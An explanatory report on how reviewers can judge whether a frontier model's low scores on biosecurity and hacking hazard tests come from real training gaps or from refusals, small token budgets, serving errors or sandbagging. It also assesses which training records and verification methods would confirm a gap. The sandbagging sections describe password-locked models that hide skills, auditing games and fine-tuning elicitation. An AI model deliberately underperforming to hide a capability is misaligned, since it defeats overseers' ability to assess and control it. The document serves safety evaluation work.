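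Something similar happened in biology with gpt-oss. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After OpenAI trained it to comply, taught it to use a web browser and gave it more practice in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and 542 questions written by experts. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the hazardous questions and the most cautious refused almost all of them, while nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless ones. A model that does well on ordinary biology and badly on hazardous biology may therefore be refusing, but filtering hazardous text out of its training data would produce the same contrast. The reviewer has to read the responses to tell refusals from wrong answers.

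Refusal rates also change without new training. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous questions rose by almost 30% because Google had added a block outside the model. Two tests of the same model, run months apart, could therefore give quite different biology scores.

A reviewer can sometimes rule refusals out. CAISI checked GLM-5.2 on ten ExploitBench tasks and found that it never refused, so open refusals probably don't explain its low score there. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, but refusals trained into the models could still have lowered their scores.

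Counting open refusals may not be enough to rule out refusal as the cause of a low score. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's security tests, but Meta noticed "soft refusals" from gpt-oss-120b.

#### Token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. The models could submit answers repeatedly and learned whether each one was right. That would be generous in an exam, but it is fairly realistic for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

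The effect of a larger budget varies widely between tests. A much larger budget than usual added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.3 points on a test of medical conversations. Newer models also scored higher than older ones when both had large budgets, so testing with a fixed small budget increasingly understates what the best models can do.

A testing budget that limits every model equally lowers their scores without creating a residual. AISI first compared open and closed models on short security tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models. A false gap is more likely when one model needs more tokens than its peers, or when testers set the limit in hours and one model is slow, as with Kimi K3 on ExploitGym.

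Running out of tokens doesn't prove that a model's budget was too small. The more reliable sign is a score that keeps rising as the budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly used up its tokens on security tasks, but its success rate on Cybench barely rose with a much larger budget, probably because it was using the tokens unproductively.

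#### Weak security skill or weak planning

AISI could not tell whether weak hacking skill or weak planning stopped models on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. A model weak at hacking in general would probably have fallen behind earlier, but step 11 might have required a technique that GLM-5.2 didn't know.

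Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model showed about as much technical skill on short tasks as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, where the other two did better. Irregular attributes the difference to sustained execution rather than knowledge of hacking techniques.

If Irregular is right, a developer would be wrong to blame GLM-5.2's weakness on a lack of security training. A reviewer could check by giving the model long tasks unrelated to security. If it stalls on those too, the weakness is in planning, and more practice on long tasks of any kind might fix it.

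#### Serving errors

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a compressed version that Z.ai also seems to serve to its customers. To check that the setup and compression hadn't harmed the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition. Any reviewer of an open-weight model can repeat this check with little effort. It would catch a badly damaged model, but both tests consist of self-contained questions, so it could miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of tool calls.

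### Hidden skill and honest weakness

Sandbagging is harder to detect than the other causes because a model can make its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two without knowing the password.

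The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' responses, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model that had learned to imitate a weaker model, and it wrongly suspected all three honest models.

In one of those false alarms, the model was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The testers expected more from a model of that apparent size and found its failures suspicious. A reviewer who predicts too high a score could likewise suspect concealment when a developer's model is simply weak.

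The first team had built these models to mislead, and it gave the honest models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In an easier trial game, the testers raised no false alarms. A model that began to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about it, or harder to catch if it adapted to the tests.

### Training the model further on the field

The most informative check is to train the model a little further on the field (fine-tuning) and see how fast its score rises. One worked example contains too little information to teach a model virology or hacking, so if the score jumps after a single example, the model must already have had most of the skill. A model that lacks the skill should improve slowly as it trains on more data.

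Greenblatt and colleagues tested the first half of this reasoning in 2024. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then trained these models on good answers to prompts without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information.

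Many biology tests are multiple-choice, so a score that doesn't jump after training on only a handful of examples doesn't rule out hidden skill. Models also recovered less of their skill when Greenblatt and colleagues trained them on answers that were often wrong, however many examples they used.

Later work has mostly confirmed that this kind of lock is easy to undo. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that intervening inside eleven models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, recovered 94% to 101% of their hidden performance. These results matched those of fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether the method would work on sandbagging that arose naturally.

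The evidence on missing skills comes from models whose developers removed a subject from the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this with medical text for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For comparison, they applied unlearning, which is later training meant to erase a subject, to normally trained models. When they then trained both kinds on medical articles, the unlearned models improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered ones improved gradually.

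Further training can therefore distinguish two cases that prompting cannot. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls a skill concealed if some prompt or password can recover it and erased if none can. By that definition, an unlearned skill counts as erased, even though a little training may bring much of it back.

Training a model on an unrelated subject can also reveal hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on encyclopedia articles quickly restored the biology knowledge of models that had only had it suppressed after pretraining, but did nothing for their filtered models. The articles can't have taught the suppressed models much about biological threats, so the knowledge must have been there already. But a model that doesn't recover may still have the skill. One of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models underperformed only on hacking challenges, and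 practice on other tasks didn't reveal its hidden ability.

### Where the result is ambiguous

Honest models can also improve after training on one example. In the second phase of the auditing game, the testers trained each model on a single correct answer and caught the sandbagging model they had missed earlier. But an honest model also rose by 10 points on science questions, and they wrongly kept it under suspicion. They failed to identify the second sandbagging model because they ran out of time to try the method on hacking challenges. They ended with two of five correct. A later analysis found that one example would have raised the second sandbagging model's hacking score by about 35 points, so a jump that large is much stronger evidence of sandbagging than a rise of 10.

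A quick rise in scores can also come from ending refusals or correcting the format of answers. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues reported that most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. A reviewer should therefore deal with refusals and formatting before measuring the gain from further training.

Slow growth is also ambiguous, because ordinary neglect leaves far more text on a subject than deliberate filtering does. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, unlearned knowledge returned with 13 times fewer tokens than the strictest filtering required, but only 1.5 times fewer than the removal of whole documents required. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites their work and *Deep Ignorance* as showing that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power to undo,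 which fits *Deep Ignorance* better than Rathi and Radford's results. A model that merely trained on less biology than usual might recover quickly enough to look as if it had been hiding what it knew.

A developer could also deliberately make a model slow to learn a subject from further training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and, periodically during the same training, pushed the model away from predicting such text. A billion-parameter model trained this way then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If a developer used this method and told a reviewer that training had simply concentrated on code, the model's slow improvement under further training would seem to support the false account.

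Results are hardest to interpret when further training achieves almost nothing. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security: it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. More security practice did not correct these weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that a lack of security training caused the low score.

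The training may also have been inadequate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was small and incomplete, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining on the filtered-out documents might have helped. Z.ai had much more success with GLM-5.3, though it was also improving the model's general ability to handle long tasks.

A comparison model would make all these results easier to interpret. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people. He then suppressed the facts while freezing the lower part of each network, which ensured that the knowledge remained there. He compared these models with versions that had never learned the facts.

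Kaleem could not separate the two groups by the models' answers. On a statistic that is 0.5 when two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they are perfectly separate, the answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The speed of relearning scored between 0.65 and 0.80, which is useful but far from decisive. That test also depended on having a version of the model that had never learned the facts, which a reviewer of a commercial model almost never has.

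Kaleem's checks gave conflicting results for ordinary unlearning methods. Measurements of the models' internal activity suggested that the facts were gone, but the models relearned them faster than models that had never known them. A reviewer who used only one of these checks could reach the wrong conclusion.

Kaleem also found that the suppressed models gave the correct answer a much lower probability than the never-taught ones did. Not having learned a fact shouldn't make a model rank the correct answer below the alternatives. Similarly, a model that never learned the material should score about as well as guessing on a multiple-choice test. A score far below that suggests that the model can identify the right answers and avoids them, or that the scoring program can't read its replies.

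### An honest score and a safe model

A developer could establish all five premises and still have a dangerous model. A residual measures how a model performs in a domain relative to its general ability, but risk depends on what the model can do. A very strong model with a large gap may therefore be more dangerous than a weak model with none. Kimi K3 probably has a gap in exploit development and GLM-5.2 has no clear one, yet K3 scores higher on ExploitBench.

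A gap also may not last, since more training in the field can close it. This worked quickly on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer controls further training, so the gap may last until the next version.

Outside tools can also make up for missing knowledge. Web browsing partly did so for gpt-oss, and supplied text did so for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

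To judge the risk, a reviewer must know how much help the model needs to close the gap. If a few hundred examples or a search tool are enough, the weakness offers little protection, even if the developer has correctly explained the low score. A model is considerably safer if it stays weak after hundreds of millions of tokens of direct training, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did, and if nobody can give it the missing information.

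## The training records that would confirm a gap

A developer's training records contain much of what a reviewer of the finished model has to guess. Whether those records confirm that training choices made the model weaker in biology or hacking depends on how likely the records would be to look the same if they hadn't.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a real training gap and some other cause, such as refusals, are equally likely. If the gap is real, there might be a 95% chance that the developer would say it trained the model mainly on code and mathematics. But so many strong models are trained heavily on both that a developer whose model was refusing could often truthfully say the same, perhaps with a probability of 85%. The statement therefore barely confirms a gap, and should raise the reviewer's confidence in one from 50% to only 53%. A record four times as likely with a training gap as with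 another cause would raise it to 80%.

### What went into the model

The most basic record is a count of the training tokens on practical biology or offensive security, with distinct tokens and repeats listed separately. A low count would support the claim that training included little of the field. A percentage is not enough, because a larger training run can include more text on a field even as the field's share of the total falls. The developer should give the same count for its previous model as a baseline, since nobody knows how much virology text is normal.

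Even an accurate count doesn't show how much the model learned. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for facts also appeared for a small reasoning skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. Mislabelling is a more practical problem. A developer who counts only documents tagged as virology will miss laboratory methods in papers tagged as medicine, and textbook chapters that another model rewrote as practice questions. Random spot checks won't easily find these, because if practical biology makes up 0.02% of the text, a sample of 10,000 documents will contain about two examples. The reviewer needs a classifier to pick out candidates first.

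A list of filters supports the same premise and may also change the explanation, because a gap caused by a filter is deliberate. O'Brien and colleagues documented their own filter in enough detail for a reviewer, including the banned terms and the share of documents removed at each stage. The classifier they used to review flagged documents took less than 1% as much computing power as training, so careful filtering need not add much computation.

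The share of documents removed can overstate or understate a filter's effect. A filter that deletes 8% of documents may remove mostly harmless medicine, while one that deletes 0.1% may catch nearly all the useful virology. The effect also depends on model size, so a list of filters can't show how large a gap to expect. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing medical tokens slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, but the effect was weaker in smaller models.

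For reinforcement learning, the developer should list its environments by field, with each field's share of computing power and the model's success rate. The number of tasks is a poor substitute because a thousand long hacking challenges may use more computing power than 100,000 arithmetic problems, and a model learns nothing from tasks it fails on every attempt. The list supports the premise that the model had little practice in the field, but it can't show whether practice in other fields carried over. It can also mislead, since a developer that files the repair of security flaws under software engineering can truthfully list no hacking environments.

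A developer that used distillation should name the teacher models and count, by field, the questions they answered, the questions they refused and the questions their providers blocked. Thousands of blocked security questions would be decent evidence for the kind of gap that The Decoder suspected in Kimi K3, though they wouldn't show what the student model had already learned in pretraining. Answers filed under general science may also contain plenty of biology.

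### How the skill developed

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, and running a hazard test on a series of them takes little compute. The scores help test the premise that is otherwise hardest to support, that training in other fields didn't carry over. If a model's coding score doubles while its virology score hardly moves, the reviewer can observe the lack of transfer instead of inferring it from the final result. Checkpoint scores also show when a gap appeared, and a score that drops only during safety training suggests that the model is refusing to answer.

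A model's score may stay flat across checkpoints because it lacks the knowledge or because it gives its answers in the wrong form, and the scores alone don't show which. A base model may do badly because it hasn't yet learned to answer questions, so testers should put a few worked examples in the prompt. Scores can also rise without the model learning any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, far more than random guessing, so a model could improve by picking up this habit. To prevent cherry-picking, the reviewer should ask for checkpoints at fixed intervals.

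An ablation is the best evidence of cause. The developer could continue training two copies of one saved checkpoint, replacing 5% of one copy's practice tasks with biology problems. If that copy's biology score rose to the predicted level while its other scores held, a lack of biology practice would be a good explanation for the gap, though not a certain one, because the added problems might also teach the model to stop refusing or to format its answers properly. An ablation on a much smaller model takes less compute but can mislead badly, since a large model may easily learn a fact that is too rare for a small one to learn.

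### How hard the testers tried

Logs of elicitation effort support the premise that the test measured the model's best performance. A good log lists every prompt, set of tools and token budget the testers tried, including failed attempts, with the score for each. It can't prove that no better prompt exists. A long log can also make the testing look more thorough than it was, because it may contain fifty slight variations on one weak prompt.

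It helps to compare the log with the developer's work on the benchmarks it advertises. If its engineers spent three weeks tuning their coding set-up and one afternoon on virology, the difference in effort may explain some of the gap.

The last record is a score that the developer predicts from the training recipe before anyone runs the test. Suppose a model's general ability suggests it will score 50%, but the developer predicts between 33% and 40%, and the model scores 36%. Because the prediction could have been wrong, its success supports the link between what the model trained on and how it performed better than an explanation written after the test would. But a developer that had arranged for the model to underperform could also predict the score accurately, so the prediction should come from a published formula fitted to other companies' models.

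Such formulas exist for ordinary benchmarks. The standard version predicts a model's error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L∞ is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from existing models. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, let the last term depend on the mixture as well. They fitted their version to 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, sorting the training text into eight kinds. For HumanEval, a coding test, the standard formula accounted for 41% of the variation between models and the new one for 92%.

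In one set of models, β for HumanEval was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 without code. Doubling the training text therefore cut the last term by 27% with code but only 12% without it. Hamidieh and colleagues also used their formula to predict the best and worst mixtures. When they trained new models on those mixtures, the models ranked as predicted.

None of their 11 benchmarks tests a hazard-relevant skill, and their "science" category is too broad to isolate virology. They also describe their estimates as associations, which seems wise because the HumanEval coefficient for mathematical text was nearly three times the one for code, and mathematics probably doesn't teach programming better than code does. Alternatively, a developer can fit a formula to its own small models, as *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) does to predict benchmark accuracy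 at larger sizes, but each mixture then needs its own training run. For now, a predicted virology score would have wide margins, so a correct prediction would be less impressive.

### Two disclosures about one model

Suppose a model scores 36% on a virology troubleshooting test, where its general ability predicts 50%. Disclosure A is only the sentence "We trained this model mainly on code and mathematics." Disclosure B gives the following details.

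- The pretraining mixture held 4 billion tokens of practical biology, used once, out of 20 trillion. The previous model's held 6 billion, used twice, out of 15 trillion.
- Reinforcement learning spent 60% of its computing power on code, 30% on mathematics and 10% on web search and office work. It had no biology environments.
- The developer tested four checkpoints on the same questions, with these results:

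| Checkpoint | Coding | Mathematics | Virology | Virology predicted from general ability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31% | 40% | 33% | 35% | −2 |
| After practice on mathematics and code begins | 44% | 57% | 34% | 41% | −7 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 68% | 82% | 36% | 50% | −14 |
| After safety training | 68% | 81% | 36% | 50% | −14 |

The developer cut its practical biology text from 12 billion tokens to 4 billion, counting repeats, yet the base model scored only 2 points below its prediction. Most of the gap appeared after pretraining, when the model improved at everything else but not at virology. Disclosure B is therefore better evidence that the choice of practice tasks caused the gap than that the pretraining mixture did. Disclosure A doesn't include enough information to tell these two explanations apart.

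| Premise | Disclosure A | Disclosure B | What would contradict the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is below a fair prediction | No support | Some, if the reviewer recalculates the prediction | A residual near zero with independently chosen benchmarks |
| Training contained little of the field | Consistent | Strong support | Large amounts of biology filed under "science" |
| Other training did not carry over | No support | Good support | Virology rising in step with mathematics |
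| The test drew out the best performance | No support | No support | A much higher score with better tools or more tokens |
| No other cause accounts for the shortfall | No support | Some, because safety training changed nothing | Virology at 49% before safety training and 36% after |

The last result in the table would be the most damaging, because it would mean that the model had the skill and safety training hid it, even though every figure about tokens and environments was accurate.

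Disclosure B still does not confirm the gap. The virology score could have stayed flat because the testers used the same poor prompt at all four checkpoints, and only elicitation logs or new tests would show that. A branch run with some biology practice added would then test whether the lack of practice caused the gap.

Reviewers can seldom get every record, so it helps to ask for those that offer the most evidence for the effort of obtaining them. The ranking below is a judgement and assumes that the developer kept ordinary engineering records.

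| Order | Record | Cost to the developer | Evidential weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores at successive checkpoints | Low, since the checkpoints exist | High |
| 2 | Elicitation logs | Very low | Moderate, and little else covers this premise |
| 3 | Environments by field, with computing power | Very low | Moderate |
| 4 | Token counts and repeats by field | Low to moderate, for sorting the text | Moderate |
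| 5 | Score predicted before the test | Low once the counts exist | Moderate at best with current formulas |
| 6 | Filters | Very low | Low, unless a filter targeted the field |
| 7 | Distilled data and blocked topics | Very low | Low, unless the developer relied on distillation |
| 8 | Ablation on the full-size model | High | Highest |

Ablation comes last only because of its cost, which may well be justified when a decision with serious consequences depends on the explanation.

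### Inferring the mixture from the finished model

All these records come from the developer, who could leave things out. One way to check them is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model trained on a particular document, usually from how well the model predicts it. According to research cited in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), however, this can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a developer used a given document. Researchers have had more success estimating the broad mixture of training data.

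Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, did this with tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. Developers often publish these even for closed models so that customers can estimate costs. Most tokenizers are built with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore carries information about the sample.

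Take an invented case with only two kinds of text. In every 1,000 bytes of code, two spaces occur together 40 times and the letters "th" 4 times. In English, the figures are 1 and 20. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, that pair must have been at least as common in the whole sample. With a as the share of code,

40a + 1(1 − a) ≥ 4a + 20(1 − a),

so code made up at least 35% of the sample. Each later merge adds more constraints like this one, and Hayase and colleagues' program finds the shares that violate them least.

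In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of text, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five natural languages and 1.3 points for five kinds of text such as books, code and academic papers. Random guessing would be off by about 20 points. The errors grew roughly a hundredfold when the researchers' sample texts came from a different source than the tokenizer's training data. For commercial products, the method estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57% for the tokenizer of the early Claude models.

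These percentages describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. For the first Llama model, Hayase and colleagues inferred that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's data, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's. Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 used GPT-3.5's, and Llama 3 extended it. Even a perfect estimate would cover only broad categories of data from when the tokenizer was built. It could cast doubt on a claim that a model was trained on a lot of code, but it would reveal almost nothing about how much virology the training data contained.

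In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the training mixture from text the model generates. They prompt the model neutrally, sort its output into categories with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. They score each estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, where 100% is a perfect match. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94–95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. It fell to 62–66% with 17 categories and to 30% with 87 programming languages.

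The high scores are less impressive than they look because most of the training text came from the web. OLMo 2's true mixture was 95.5% web text, so guessing 100% would have given an overlap of 95.5%, compared with LLMSurgeon's 89%. The estimates are worst for small categories. For Olmo 3, the method estimated that Wikipedia made up 8.3% of the data, when the true figure was 0.04%. An error of that size would be far larger than any plausible share of laboratory biology. Luo and colleagues add that extensive post-training may distort the estimates, and nearly every model a reviewer examines has had a lot of it.

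### Comparing siblings

A comparison is cleaner when both models are built on the same base, as with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Newer methods are designed to infer from such a pair what the later training contained.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates each category's share of the training data by comparing the parameters of a base model with those of a version trained further. It constructs 15 points along the path between the two and measures how strongly sample texts from each category would push the model towards the finished version at each point. Categories that push harder probably had a larger share. The average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models. Assuming equal shares would have given an error of 15.4, so the GPT-2 estimates reduced the error by only about a third. The method needs sample texts from the same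 source as the training data, and its tests didn't include reinforcement learning.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) attempts to infer the pretraining mixture from a model's parameters alone, using mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. The models have at most 150,000 parameters, and a frontier model is millions of times larger.

Methods that detect distillation by comparing a model with an earlier relative are more developed. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how much more probable each teacher's text is under the later model than under the earlier one. The largest increase identifies the likely teacher. In 19 controlled cases with four candidates each, the method was almost always right. When it used only the later model's probabilities,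 it failed for most of the models tested.

A reviewer could try this on Kimi K3, with an earlier Kimi model for comparison, to check the distillation allegation. But Rawat and colleagues tested the method on student models that had a single teacher, used in the last stage of training, and a company's process may be much more complicated. Identifying the teacher also wouldn't reveal which topics Moonshot had asked it about, and the suggested explanation for K3's weak hacking depends on those topics.

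### Proving what a model trained on

A developer can offer stronger evidence if it prepares during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer gives a verifier a transcript of the run, containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier then makes three checks.

First, the starting parameters and the order of the data must follow from a code computed from the whole dataset. Changing a single character would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset to match the same checkpoints. Second, the verifier looks for short-term memorisation, which it measures as

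memorisation = average error on text kept out of training − error on the text in question.

This normally peaks just after the model trains on a text, so there will be no peak for a text that the developer listed but never used. Third, the verifier repeats selected stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the first two checks add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. Repeating training requires additional computation.

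Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion. It was good at catching developers who claimed to have used data they had left out. For a claimed domain gap, though, the worry is that a developer will hide biology text the model did train on. The memorisation check can't find undeclared text, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Repeating a stretch of training revealed an extra 5% of code in that stretch. In the invented example, an undeclared 4 billion tokens spread evenly through the run would add only 0.02% to each stretch, or 250 times less. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, since the model generates much of that data during training.

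Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address the problem of hidden additions. Their software records a fingerprint of the model and its data at every update, chains the records together so that nobody can alter one later, and replays a random 1% of updates. If a developer slips undeclared text into n updates, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^n,

or about 95% for 300 updates. Spreading the text thinly therefore makes detection more likely, because it affects more updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software slowed training by up to 19%. Anyone can later check whether a particular passage was in the data.

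Liu and Sharma's results fall well short of certifying a frontier model. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and the practical version of their method assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records. The developer also has to run that program from the start of training, so the method can't help with a model that already exists. Fingerprints match exact passages, so a search for the original protocol would miss a paraphrased version. A reviewer who wants to know the total amount of virology in the training data still has to examine the declared data, but can trust that the declaration is complete.

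### Secrecy and weak spots

Developers have two reasonable objections to handing over such records, and the first is commercial. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that companies may hesitate to reveal transcripts of their training, and working out a full pretraining mixture takes a lot of expensive experiments. But confirming a gap takes only a few figures about one field. Learning that a model was trained on 4 billion tokens of practical biology wouldn't help a competitor build a better coding model. Hayase and colleagues also showed that some of the broader figures are hard to keep secret anyway.

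The second objection is that the records could help an attacker. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that revealing which fields a model has seen little of may expose its vulnerabilities. Records of hazard-relevant skills carry a further danger. A record showing that an open-weight model knows plenty of biology but was never trained to use it would be very useful to a reviewer, but an attacker could also infer from it that a little extra training might be enough to give the model that skill.

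Confidential access addresses most of both objections. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computing cluster that has no outside connection and that both the developer and the verifier trust. The developer might then need to give the verifier only fingerprints of the data and parameters, and load the originals only on that cluster.

Cryptography may eventually let the reviewer check these records without seeing anything sensitive. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and parameters, and auditors later request the results of calculations on them. For example, an auditor could request the number of documents that an agreed classifier labels as virology.

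Proving a whole training run this way is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a modest image model. *zkLLMPoT* proves claims about the resulting checkpoint, such as its performance on chosen data, without re-running the training. It warns that a developer who knows the test data in advance can fit the checkpoint to them. A dishonest developer would want the model to fail a hazard test, so the reviewer should keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to a checkpoint.

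Confidential review requires the public to trust the reviewer, and other researchers can't repeat the work. The reviewer can reduce that problem without releasing any token counts by publishing a list of the records it examined, which premises they supported and what results would have changed its verdict.

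## What developers publish and what the law requires

Commercial developers rarely publish how much practical biology or offensive security material they train their models on, and neither European nor American law requires them to. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, where some can see training data. But most of those evaluators study alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and their agreements don't mention explaining low scores on hazard tests.

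### Reports, model cards and system cards

Developers describe their models in technical reports, in shorter model cards published with downloadable weights, and in system cards, which focus on safety tests. The table compares the technical report *GLM-5*, the model cards *GLM-5.3* and *Kimi K3*, OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and Ai2's fully open release of Olmo 3.

| Document | Tokens by field | Fields practised in reinforcement learning | Distillation sources |
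|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 report | A total and a few figures for code | Yes, with rough shares for one stage | Its own earlier checkpoints |
| GLM-5.3 model card | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3 model card | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 system card | No | No | No |
| Olmo 3 release | By source, with searchable data | Yes | Yes |

The GLM-5 report is the most informative of the four commercial documents, especially about reinforcement learning. The first stage of this training covered mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, in roughly equal amounts. The second covered agent tasks, including more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, command-line work and difficult web searches. The last covered general uses such as writing, translation and role play.

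A reviewer can work out from this that science made up about a quarter of one training stage. But "science" might include a lot of biology or almost none, and the developers don't say how they divided computing power between the stages. They also give no success rates by field, so a reviewer can't tell whether the model learned much from its science problems.

The same report describes distillation as the final step, with checkpoints from earlier stages of GLM-5's own training serving as teachers to restore skills that later stages had eroded. The developers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to filter mathematics and science problems, keeping those that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but these stronger models could.

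Selecting problems this way can create a gap, even though it differs from training on another model's answers. If GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro refused a virology problem, the filter would discard it as unsolvable, and GLM-5 would never practise it. The report doesn't say whether this happened, and a list of distillation sources wouldn't show it.

Readers can estimate how much of GLM-5's training text was about software repair, but not how much was about biology, security or any other subject. The 160 billion distinct tokens of software problems and fixes would make up about 10% of the 1.55 trillion tokens in mid-training if the developers used each token once.

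GLM-5.3's model card refers readers to the GLM-5 technical report, which Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University wrote before GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 came out. That report can't cover the security tasks that Z.ai added later. A reviewer would most want to know about those tasks, because GLM-5.3's exploitation scores more than doubled.

Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3 links to a separate full report. The card describes the model's size and design and lists its scores on 45 benchmarks, but includes nothing about its training data. None of the benchmarks is devoted to hazardous biology or offensive security, so someone who read only the card wouldn't learn that K3 trails in exploit development.

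On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, K3 scored 72.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8, but according to a footnote in the card, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks. If Moonshot scored those refusals as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 74 had it attempted those tasks and done as well on them as on the rest. Refusals may therefore explain K3's whole lead, and a reviewer who used this benchmark to estimate K3's general ability could expect too much of K3 elsewhere.

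OpenAI describes the training data for GPT-5.6 in one paragraph. The data came from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, and filters reduced the personal information and harmful content in it. In that paragraph, OpenAI gives sexual material as the only example of harmful content and doesn't mention biology or hacking. OpenAI was more specific about the biology text it cut from gpt-oss's training data.

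OpenAI treats both versions of GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology and security and applies its safeguards accordingly, so it has less need to explain how it trained the model. A developer that cites its training to justify weaker safeguards ought to provide more evidence than OpenAI does.

The system card is much more detailed about tests. For virology troubleshooting, it gives the number of questions, their format and the scoring rule, and it says OpenAI tested its models at maximum reasoning effort. These details help a reviewer catch mismatches, such as OpenAI's use of 350 questions when SecureBio's July 2026 version of the Virology Capabilities Test has 279. Scores from the two may not be comparable. OpenAI also says it tried several elicitation methods and that the results are a lower bound, but it doesn't publish a log of those attempts.

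Later system cards devote a similar amount of space to training. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section on page 7. The assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71.

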